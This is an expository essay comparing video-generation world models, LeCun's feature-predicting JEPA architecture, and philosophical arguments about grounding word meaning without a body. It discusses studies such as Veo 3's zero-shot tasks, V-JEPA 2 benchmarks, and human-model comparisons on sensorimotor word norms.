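NVIDIA counts this footage in clips, but its minimum length in hours can be estimated. Of the clips with sound, 76.4 million last at least 30 seconds each, which adds up to more than 630,000 hours. That is almost five times the length of HowTo100M, the collection of instructional videos, and it leaves out shorter and silent clips.

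*Cosmos 3* reports that the model still often struggled with physical interactions in settings that are rare in the footage, such as warehouses and robot workplaces. NVIDIA responded with a second training stage of 74.7 million clips, chosen more strictly and with much more footage of robots, driving and people handling objects. It also added computer simulations of collisions, liquids and soft materials. Programmers wrote the physics in these simulations, so any improvement the simulations bring is not evidence that recordings alone are enough.

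Developers disclose much less about where their videos come from. NVIDIA refers only to "diverse data sources", and its largest collection of first-person video with recorded movements is proprietary. Wiedemer and colleagues describe the training data for video models only as web-scale. Outside researchers therefore can't check how closely a test resembles a model's training data.

### Actions that nobody recorded

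A world model in LeCun's sense predicts the results of actions, but most videos come with no record of the actions taken. In *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (2024), Bruce, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Genie, a model that infers the missing actions. They trained it on about 30,000 hours of online videos of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps. The videos show the character but not the buttons the player pressed. Wu and colleagues cite Genie as evidence that a model can learn interactive environments from unlabelled video.

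The team trained two networks together to recover something like the buttons. The first receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change between them as one of only eight codes. The second receives the frames so far and the code, and predicts the next frame. A choice among eight codes can carry only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so the pair does best when the code conveys whatever matters most for the next frame and can't be predicted from the earlier ones. In a platform game, that is largely what the player just did.

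Another network then learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. After training, the team discards the network that had access to the next frame, and a player chooses the codes instead. The codes have no names, so the player has to try each one to learn what it does. But a code that moves the character right in one picture usually does the same in another. The player can also start from a photograph or sketch that was not in Genie's training data.

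Platform games are a favourable case because one character moves and one person controls it. In a home video, the least predictable change might come from the camera, a child or a dog, and a code would then describe that change without corresponding to anything a person or robot could do. Genie also learned from actions that players had chosen for their own reasons. If they nearly always jumped at the edge of a gap, the videos contain little evidence of what happens when a player doesn't jump.

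NVIDIA relies mainly on recorded actions instead. The second training stage of Cosmos 3 includes 61,300 hours of footage paired with data on the movements of heads, hands, robots, vehicles or cameras. That is less than a tenth of the minimum estimate for its ordinary video. The model learns to predict video from actions, to infer actions from video, and to generate both together. For 4,600 of those hours, software estimated the camera's movement from ordinary clips, so some of the missing actions can be worked out from the video alone.

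### Tasks that Veo 3 had not trained on

The strongest evidence for the view comes from Wiedemer and colleagues, who analysed 18,384 generated videos. They gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, from which it produced an eight-second video. They generated twelve videos for each of 62 tasks and judged how many succeeded themselves. They then measured performance on seven more tasks, using larger sets of images.

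Some of the 62 tasks were standard problems in computer vision, such as sharpening a blurred photograph, while others involved physical events, handling objects or solving puzzles. One task, interpreting an inkblot, has no correct answer. Of the other 61, Veo 3 succeeded in at least nine of twelve attempts on 30, including 13 on which it succeeded every time. It succeeded four times or fewer on 19.

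| Task | Successes in 12 videos |
|---|---|
| Two robot hands open a jar | 12 |
| A mirrored ball rolls through a room, with correct reflections | 12 |
| A hand lets go of a rock in water | 10 |
| A hand lets go of a bottle cap in water | 7 |
| Objects fall on Earth | 6 |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
| A burner lights under a material that may catch fire | 3 |
| A mouse finds its way through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
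| Numbered bubbles pop in order | 1 |

The range is impressive for a model whose developers had not trained it for these tasks, but the selection makes its record look better than it is. Veo 3 managed each of the tasks that have a correct answer among the 62 at least once, and a separate list describes more than a dozen others that it failed. In one, a falling glass hits the floor without breaking and then turns upright. In another, a golf ball passes through a vase's neck, which is too narrow for it.

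The success rates also depend on what counts as success. When asked to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, Veo 3 had the person use a tool in eleven of twelve videos, but the tool passed through the glass in all but one of those. The model had evidently learned what people do in such situations much better than it had learned that glass is solid.

Mazes provide firmer evidence because the team generated new ones at random, so Veo 3 can't have seen their solutions, and a program checked that the moving circle never crossed a wall. Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts for 78% of the five-by-five mazes. Its predecessor Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier, did so for 14%. Google's system uses a language model to rewrite the user's instructions, and that model probably solved some tasks, such as a simple Sudoku, but the team found that Gemini 2.5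 Pro, a language model, could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone.

When Veo 3 had to line up between one and nine animals from a photograph, at least one of its ten attempts showed the right number 93% of the time. That result is weaker than it looks, because ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than chance when the change was a rotation or reflection.

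Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound, because a better instruction might reveal an ability that theirs did not. Some evidence supports this, since Veo 3's success rate at completing a random pattern symmetrically ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the wording. But this also means that getting a good score required searching for the right wording. Veo 3 was better at marking out the objects in a photograph when the instruction asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video production. Some of the skills it was not specifically trained for may therefore come from common filming practices.

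The study's larger measurements did not cover physics, because the team considered other tests sufficient. Its evidence that Veo 3 learned how matter behaves therefore comes mainly from a few scenes with twelve videos each. The clear improvement over Veo 2 shows that the models are getting better at many visual tasks, but the cause could be more footage, a larger network or changes that Google has not described.

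### From prediction to causes

According to this view, video generators predict their footage well, and physical causes produce that footage, so the generators must have learned to represent those causes. That conclusion is weak because a network may predict typical footage well without tracking what causes what.

Suppose that nearly every glass that falls in the training clips lands on a hard floor and shatters. A network that has only learned that falling glasses shatter will predict these clips as well as one that represents how hard the floor is. Their predictions differ only when a glass lands on something soft, such as a mattress. If one clip in ten thousand shows this, the difference hardly affects the average error, and training does little to favor the second network.

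*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish observation from intervention. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ when someone observes $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is its probability when someone brings $x$ about. Training on recordings rewards a good estimate of the first probability. The second can be quite different if people in the videos had reasons for what they did, for example if they only ever dropped glasses they wanted to break.

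Supporters can reply that variety solves the problem. Enough footage will contain mattresses, carpets, plastic glasses and accidents, and a network will then need so many shortcuts that representing hardness becomes simpler. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how much variety is enough, and filters that remove unattractive or uneventful clips may remove some of the exceptions. Researchers can distinguish a network that represents hardness from one that relies on shortcuts only by testing what each predicts in situations unlike its training clips, and outsiders can't easily design such tests while the footage remains secret.

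## The view that models should predict abstract features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun and his colleagues object to training networks to predict pixels. They argue that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, so making a network generate it is wasteful. They propose that a network should instead predict abstract features of what comes next, and should learn which features to use.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, contrast the path of a moving object, which a network can predict, with the exact position of every leaf on a tree, which it can't. If a network's error depends on every pixel, it uses some of its limited weights and training on leaves and ripples, even though no amount of training will let it predict where each leaf will be a second later.

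### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In its statement of purpose, AMI Labs says that predicting what comes next has been "astonishingly successful" for language, but that much of the data from cameras and other sensors is unpredictable and generative approaches don't work well on it. The company plans to build models that predict abstract representations and include actions, so that a system can compare the likely results of different plans.

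LeCun has repeated the argument in public throughout 2026. In September he told a Paris audience that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence and presented his own design as an alternative, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In October he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. He said in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) that understanding language "turns out to be easy", while understanding the real world does not.

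These remarks identify a real gap, but they don't show that predicting pixels causes it. Robots might lag because they lack touch, or because few recordings include actions. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. People who build video generators could make the same argument. LeCun also co-wrote the more cautious study by Garrido and colleagues, who wrote that poor results from pixel-predicting models did not prove that such models can't learn intuitive physics.

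### How the architecture works

LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA ("embedding" is another word for representation). V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, applies it to video. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The software cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels across two frames, and hides many of them. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels has 2,048 blocks.
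2. The encoder receives only the visible blocks and turns each into a representation, which in the largest model is a list of 1,408 numbers.
3. The predictor receives these representations, along with markers for where and when the hidden blocks belong. It predicts a representation for each hidden block.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder receives the complete clip and computes the representations that the predictor should have produced.
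5. The software measures the difference and adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce it. It then moves the copy's weights slightly towards the encoder's.

The loss is

$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the complete clip, $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $P_\phi$ is the predictor and $\Delta_y$ marks the places of the hidden blocks. $E_{\bar\theta}$ is the slow copy. The small 1 means that the software adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them, and only hidden blocks count. The letters sg stand for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat the copy's output as fixed when working out how to change the weights. The copy changes only through the update

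$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

with $m$ just below 1. If $m$ were 0.999, the copy would move a thousandth of the way towards the encoder at each step.

The representations are almost as large as the picture. A block contains 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 1,536 numbers, and its representation contains 1,408. So if the encoder drops the leaves, the reason is how it was trained, not a lack of space.

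The MIT network that learned from television predicted AlexNet's fixed features, whereas a JEPA learns its features and its predictions together.

### A ball, a tree and the wind

Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day, and a network has to predict the frame half a second ahead. The ball covers 400 pixels and the leaves cover 10,000. For simplicity, let every pixel be either dark (0) or light (1). The ball is light, the lawn behind it is dark, and the leaf pixels flicker at random.

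A network trained to minimize squared error on pixels does best on the leaves by predicting 0.5 everywhere, which gives an error of 0.25 per pixel, or 2,500 in total. If it puts the ball in entirely the wrong place, it gets 400 pixels wrong where it drew the ball and 400 where the ball really is, which adds 800 to the error.

The leaves' error of 2,500 does little direct harm if no change to the weights can reduce it. But real leaves are partly predictable, because branches sway back and forth. If the network learns enough about swaying to cut the error from 0.25 to 0.17 per leaf pixel, the pixel loss falls by 800. Placing the ball correctly would lower the loss by the same amount, although the ball matters more for almost any purpose.

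Suppose a JEPA's representation of each block records whether it contains leaves, whether it contains the ball, and how the leaves are arranged. The predictor can infer the first two from the visible frames, but the arrangement of the leaves adds error. The encoder can remove this error by no longer recording the arrangement. A pixel-predicting network can't remove it this way because the arrangement is part of the recorded frame it has to predict.

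Predicting the ball in the wrong place still raises the loss, but only if the encoder records the ball. The encoder could lower the loss further by leaving out the ball too.

### Collapse and how to prevent it

In the extreme case, the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every block of every clip. The predictor is then always right, so the loss is zero, but the representations contain no information, a failure researchers call collapse. Pixel prediction doesn't have this problem because the correct answer is a recorded frame, which the network can't change.

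V-JEPA 2 relies on the stop-gradient and the slow copy to prevent collapse. If training could adjust both sides of the comparison, it could reduce the error simply by making them alike. Because the copy is held fixed at each step, the encoder and predictor have to match targets that still differ from block to block. But the copy follows the encoder over time, so a constant output is still a possible solution, though training tends not to reach it. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) note in *LeVJEPA* that the method works in practice but has no mathematical guarantee.

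Kuhn and colleagues, who include LeCun, removed the slow copy and the predictor altogether. Their model, LeVJEPA, has a single encoder, which receives a full view of a clip and several smaller crops of the same moments. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{inv} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{SIGReg}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{inv}$ is the average squared distance between the representations of the crops and that of the full view. A constant output would reduce this part to zero. To compute $\mathcal{L}_{SIGReg}$, the software takes the representations of many clips, measures them along randomly chosen directions, and penalises any direction in which the values don't spread out in a standard bell curve. A constant output has no spread in any direction, so it incurs a large penalty. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.02 in every experiment.

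Trained on the same small set of action clips, LeVJEPA did as well as V-JEPA 2 or better, with between a sixth and a twentieth of the computing. Hiding 95% of the blocks at random raised LeVJEPA's accuracy at naming objects in photographs from 33.9% to 47.6%. Its crops and full views cover the same stretch of time, so it never has to predict a later moment from an earlier one. Its success is therefore clearer evidence for learning without predicting pixels than for learning by predicting the future.

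### What V-JEPA 2 learned

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and a million photographs. General YouTube footage supplied most of the hours but only 19% of the training examples. Instructional videos from HowTo100M supplied 32%, and photographs, each repeated to make a motionless clip, supplied 25%.

The team also filtered the general footage, keeping scenes that resembled the training clips of four smaller collections. They later tested V-JEPA 2 on all four. The model did not train on the test videos, but some of its internet video was chosen to resemble them. In an experiment with a smaller model, this filtering raised the average score on six recognition tests by 1.4 points.

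Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million samples added 1.0 point to the same average, less than the 1.5 points gained by enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion weights. Longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for a final average of 88.2%.

For these tests, the team froze the encoder and trained a small extra network, called a probe, to name the action or object from the encoder's representations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models of about a billion weights. The hand actions come from Something-Something v2, a collection in which one frame is usually not enough to identify the action.

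| Model | Main training task | Hand actions | General human actions | Objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicting features of hidden video | 75.3 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| InternVideo2 | Matching video with text | 69.7 | 89.4 | 85.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 56.1 | 82.8 | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Learning from images without text | 50.7 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP2 | Matching images with text | 49.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

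V-JEPA 2 clearly leads on movement, reaching 77.3% on hand actions with sharper clips, but is slightly behind the best models on appearance. Its 19-point lead over VideoMAEv2 fits LeCun's argument, but this isn't a controlled comparison of features with pixels. The two models trained on different data, and the VideoMAEv2 figures come from earlier work with a similar but possibly not identical test.

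Kuhn and colleagues compared video with still images in a better-controlled experiment. They trained DINOv2 on separate frames from LeVJEPA's training videos, with the same amount of computing. LeVJEPA was nearly twice as accurate on movement, so it evidently learned from the order of the frames as well as their content.

V-JEPA 2 also did well at anticipating actions in EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a dataset of 100 hours of cooking filmed by head-mounted cameras in 45 kitchens. The model receives video that stops one second before an action begins, and its predictor computes features for the frame one second ahead. A probe then chooses the five most likely actions from 3,568 labels, such as "wash sink". The right action was among the five 39.7% of the time, averaged so that rare actions count as much as common ones. The previous best score was 27.6%, from a system built on a language model with 8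 billion weights.

The gap is one second, as in the MIT experiment, but there are thousands of possible answers instead of four. Accuracy falls at longer gaps, and the test covers only kitchens. TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes H-JEPA, which LeCun and others proposed in October 2026 for longer predictions. It is a stack of models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below.

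### Detail that turns out to matter

Details that are hard to predict can still matter, though LeCun's argument treats them as unimportant. A hairline crack in a cup is hard to predict from the rest of the picture, yet it determines whether the cup holds tea. Whether a box at the edge of a shelf falls can depend on a few millimetres. The JEPA loss includes no term for how the representations will later be used.

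V-JEPA 2 lost important detail. Its training loss covered only the hidden blocks, so nothing required its representations of visible blocks to record exactly what was there. TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) reports that the model missed the boundaries between objects, and that poor depth perception led robots to close their grippers too early or drop what they were carrying.

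Supporters can reply that such failures call for a better loss, not a return to pixels. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) extended the loss to the visible blocks and applied it at several depths inside the encoder. It also used more data and a larger model, with up to 2 billion weights. The best score on hand actions rose only from 77.3% to 77.7%, and the score for predicting upcoming actions in kitchens rose from 39.7% to 40.8%. But a robot arm's success rate at grasping rose by 20 percentage points.

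The recognition tests therefore showed researchers little sign of the missing detail. They could correct the omission once robots had trouble grasping things, but they may not notice other omissions until someone tries a task that depends on the missing information.

Ignoring detail also has advantages. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites an analysis in which feature-predicting models coped better than pixel-reconstructing ones when the picture was corrupted or something blocked part of the view, which would help a robot with a dirty lens. But a model that responds less to small changes in the picture may also respond less to important differences of a few millimetres.

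### Checking what a model has learned

When Veo 3 generated a glass that hit the floor and turned itself upright, anyone could see the mistake. Mistakes by V-JEPA 2 are harder to see because it produces lists of numbers, which look much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Even the training loss is a poor guide to the quality of the features. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues V-JEPA training on surgical video, explains that the loss can fall as the representations change, without the features becoming more useful. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 might mean that the predictions improved or that the encoder now produces features that are easier to predict. A pixel loss doesn't have this ambiguity because its targets, the recorded frames, stay the same.

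Researchers can still test these models with probes, or by checking whether their prediction error rises when something impossible happens. But a probe detects only what it was designed to detect. It is also trained on labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model. Assran and colleagues' probe had four layers, so it could have learned part of the task itself.

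People can watch a video generator's output, but an attractive video can distract them from bad physics. Assran and colleagues complain that researchers working on video generators for robots often judge predictions by how faithful and realistic they look instead of by whether a robot can plan with them.

### Generators also compress

The contrast between pixels and features is less sharp than LeCun suggests. Cosmos 3 predicts compressed pieces of video, and so did the earlier Cosmos model that Assran and colleagues compared with their own.

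The main difference is that a generator's compressed pieces have to preserve the leaves well enough to draw them, while a JEPA's compressed representations don't need enough detail to produce a picture.

A video generator has to compute an arrangement of leaves, even though any plausible one would do. In Assran and colleagues' robot experiments, choosing a single action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with a model built on V-JEPA 2. Cosmos was also much larger, so the prediction target may not explain the whole difference.

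Generators have an advantage when the unpredictable part is the important part. Suppose the ball is about to hit a tree root and could bounce left or right. A generator can run several times and show both outcomes. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that V-JEPA makes a single prediction, and proposes a variant that predicts a range of possible futures with their probabilities. Under V-JEPA's loss, the best prediction for each number is its median. So if the ball goes left 60% of the time, a number that records its direction will indicate left, with no sign of the 40% chance that it goes right.

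## The view that recordings and words can ground concepts without a body

Supporters of the third view think that a system can learn to connect words to things from text and recordings together, without a body. V-JEPA 2 can represent a cup but has no word for it, while a language model trained only on text uses the word "cup" fluently but has never received a picture of one. Opponents object that a machine that only relates symbols to other symbols never connects them to the things they stand for, an argument older than today's AI systems.

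### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more words to look up. An adult who already speaks English might still manage, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by matching patterns in the Chinese to a language and a world she knows. Harnad thought the task would be impossible for someone with no first language, who would have nothing to match the patterns to. He thought a computer program that works only with symbols was closer to this second case.

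His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A symbolic program handles its symbols purely by their shapes, according to explicit rules.
2. Within the program, symbols are connected only to other symbols.
3. Symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning of their own, just as the words in a book mean something only because readers understand them.
4. Therefore, the program's symbols have only the meaning that people give them.

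Defenders of symbolic AI replied that a program gets meaning once someone connects it to the world in the right way, for instance through a camera. Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. He proposed two kinds of sensory representation. An iconic representation closely copies the pattern an object produces on the senses, and lets a system tell two cups apart. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish cups from bowls and everything else, and lets the system identify an object as a cup. The names of such categories become the first grounded symbols, and language can build on them. Someone who can already identify cups and handles can learn "mug" from the definition "a sturdy cup with a handle".

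Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the categorical features, and networks now do something similar with photographs. Recordings could therefore play a considerable part in his 1990 solution, because a camera image is a sensory pattern. But he also wanted a theory of the mind to explain how people manipulate objects, as well as how they distinguish, name and describe them, and recordings help much less with explaining manipulation. In *Language writ large*, a later dialogue with ChatGPT, he maintains that language models "completely lack" sensorimotor grounding, which involves movement as well as sensation. He suggests that the models do so well partly because human language at a large enough scale has constraints of its own that make their output coherent.

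### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study language and computing, applied the objection to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding, define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

This is a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can use it to communicate. "Open the window!", for example, goes with the wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out $i$ from $e$. They argue as follows:

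1. Meaning connects the forms of language, such as marks and sounds, with something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Forms alone don't provide enough information to learn the connection.
4. Therefore, a language model can't learn meaning from such data, however much of it there is.

The third premise is the contentious one, and they support it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

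The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies with the kind of praise that B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks, and the octopus can't help when she asks how to make a weapon.

The story has proved a poor forecast of what text-trained systems would be able to do. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency as a prompt to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give relevant advice. They have the advantage of training on far more varied text than two islanders could exchange, including many accounts of what people did when they met bears.

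But good advice doesn't settle whether the third premise is false. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, though they allowed that it might succeed at some language tasks without understanding. They discuss translation software that learns from separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences to compare. If it became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If any success can be explained this way, the dispute is largely about what should count as meaning, and better test scores won't end it.

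Another of their thought experiments is more relevant to recordings. Suppose a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to indicate which words go with which pictures, and someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller say that the model has no way to connect the question to the picture. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that connected the two, to the extent that the data reflected what speakers intended. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a vision-language model trained on captioned images or a network trained on narrated video, because the second premise is false for both. How much meaning such a model could learn depends on how well the words match the pictures, and in instructional videos the match is often poor.

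Bender and Koller also argue that children don't learn language from passive exposure such as television. They cite a 1976 observation that Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes didn't learn German, and a 2007 report that infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by listening to a live speaker but not to Mandarin television or radio. They conclude that children need to share attention with another person to learn language.

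More recent evidence makes that conclusion look too strong. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal infants, whom adults seldom address directly. The infants knew common nouns, and also greeting terms that they could have learned only by overhearing other people. But an infant who overhears a greeting is in the room and can look at whoever has just come in, so the study doesn't show that television would have worked as well. Even if infants failed to learn from television, that wouldn't show that a network trained on far more footage must fail too.

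### Which premises the philosophers reject

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects Harnad's third premise. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", beings that think without being able to sense anything. Their concepts would get their content from inference. A pure thinker could have the concept of a prime number, for instance, because of how it reasons about division.

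The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill had already suggested that a language model's words might get their meaning from their roles in reasoning, but they offered this as an alternative to reference. Chalmers makes the stronger claim that a pure thinker's thoughts can be true or false in the ordinary sense. For example, a pure thinker that believed there was a largest prime number would be wrong.

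This is most convincing for mathematics and logic. It's harder to see how inference alone could make a thought be about cups, because something quite unlike a cup might fit the same pattern of inferences. Chalmers's reply also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's octopus argument. He lists it separately, as an argument about communicative intent, and a being might think without knowing what anyone else meant by a message.

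In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Harnad's argument was aimed only at symbolic AI, whereas neural networks calculate with vectors, or lists of numbers. A similar question arises for vectors, and Mollo and Millière answer that a representation can refer to something because of its causal and selective history. They therefore accept that meaning requires a connection to the world, but deny that the connection has to run through the system's own body.

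Suppose a network learns to sort photographs of kitchens, and one number in its representation rises whenever a cup is in the picture. The causal part of the number's history is that light from real cups produced the photographs. Training then selected the number's response to cups because it helped the network identify them correctly. On an account of this kind, the number represents cups. If it rises for a bowl, it misrepresents the bowl as a cup, because training selected it to detect cups.

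The same reasoning, applied to text, contradicts Bender and Koller's third premise. Cups affected the people who wrote about them, and those people's writing affected the model, so the forms are causally connected to cups even though the model receives only forms. The selective part is harder to establish, because pretraining on text rewards a model for predicting the word "cup", and it isn't obvious that this selects for tracking cups as well as the word. The case for reference is easier to make when training rewards a network for matching words to pictures of the right objects.

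Not all psychologists who think concepts depend on experience insist that concepts require a body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes concepts as also depending on the situation and on regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) proposes treating the need for grounding as an empirical question. She argues that if nobody can measure a difference between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to those concepts.

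### How language models rate words

Psychologists have collected human ratings that allow this kind of comparison. In *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) asked 3,500 people how strongly they experience 39,707 concepts through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five parts of the body. The Glasgow norms contain ratings from 829 people on scales such as how good or bad a thing is and how easy it is to imagine.

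*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google, according to PolyU, the Hong Kong university that led the research. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales that had little to do with the senses or movement, less close on the sensory scales, and least close on the scales for bodily action. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales.

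An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), covered only the two OpenAI models. The team gave each model nearly the same instructions as the human participants, averaged its ratings over four runs, and calculated the correlation between its ranking of the words and the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

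| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median of 7 scales) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and bodily action (median of 11 scales) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models' ratings of whether a word refers to something good or bad correlated with people's ratings at above 0.90. People often write about what they like and dislike, but they seldom describe how they move their legs.

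GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 had trained only on text. GPT-4's advantage was generally larger on scales more closely related to vision, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales. This suggests that training on images may have helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, so Xu and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the images.

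A model can match people well on abstract features but less well on abstract words. GPT-4's median correlation with people was 0.56 for the more abstract half of the words and 0.65 for the more concrete half. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) likewise argues that language models ground the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people.

The gap on the sensory scales might also have causes other than missing experience. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* compares four models with people on 385 words. Sensory and bodily ratings again matched less well than other kinds, but newer models did better than older ones. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites an experiment in which further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved a model's performance. Those ratings are only numbers attached to words, so if they can narrow the gap, people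 can write down some of the missing information.

The ratings also measure something quite general. Someone who rates "cup" highly for experience through the hands is saying that people usually handle cups. A model could learn this from text and match the human rating exactly without being able to estimate how heavy a particular cup is.

### Learning words from one child's recordings

A language model is trained on far more text than any child hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested what a network could learn from more realistic material. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life in that period and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child.

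One network turned each frame into a list of numbers and another did the same for each utterance. The training software moved the two lists closer together if the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and further apart if they didn't. A common form of the error for this method, called contrastive learning, is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(f_i,u_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(f_i,u_j)/\tau}}$$

where $f_i$ is the representation of a frame, $u_i$ is that of its own utterance, and the sum runs over all the utterances in a batch. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. With four utterances that all fit the frame equally well, the fraction is a quarter and the error is 1.39. If the fraction for the right utterance rises to 0.9, the error falls to 0.11.

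The network's training data didn't label which object in a frame an utterance was about, or whether it was about anything visible. But if people say "ball" in many different scenes, and those scenes have a ball in common more often than anything else, the word's representation moves towards the representations of balls.

Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures and checking whether it picked the matching picture. They first tested 22 concepts using frames from the child's recordings, then 64 concepts using pictures of single objects on a white background.

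| Model | Child's recordings | White background |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Same training, with utterances randomly reassigned to frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images and captions from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The model's score fell to chance when the utterances were reassigned, which shows that it learned from words and sights occurring together. Its original score of 61.6% is impressive for so little material and is good evidence that a learner can acquire some vocabulary by associating words with pictures.

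The comparison with CLIP on the child's own recordings makes the model look better than it is, though, because the test pictures show the same home and surroundings as its training footage. It did much worse on pictures with white backgrounds, where it was right more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 concepts. Some of the 64 words were rare in the recordings. "Pizza" and "kayak" appeared only three times each, compared with 481 times for "ball".

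One of the model's errors shows how association can differ from reference. It was poor at identifying hands because people mainly talked about the child's hands when the child was playing with sand, so it learned to associate "hand" with sand. A person who was there could have followed the speaker's gaze or gesture. The contrastive loss has no term for what the speaker meant, the part of meaning that Bender and Koller emphasise.

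The model also had no body, but its training data came from a child who did. The child turned towards interesting things, and adults named them in response. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement contributed to the model's success. Footage from a camera on a shelf might have been much less useful, so the result doesn't show that concepts can be grounded without any body being involved.

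### Referring to cups and predicting them

Vong and colleagues' model learned from separate still frames rather than continuous video, so it could connect the word "ball" with balls without any evidence of how a ball rolls. Finding out whether infant footage can also teach a network physics requires different tests.

A system can also predict fairly well how cups behave without having a word for them, just as a word can be about cups even in a system that predicts their behaviour badly. V-JEPA, which learned without language, detected impossible events better than two vision-language models with large vocabularies.

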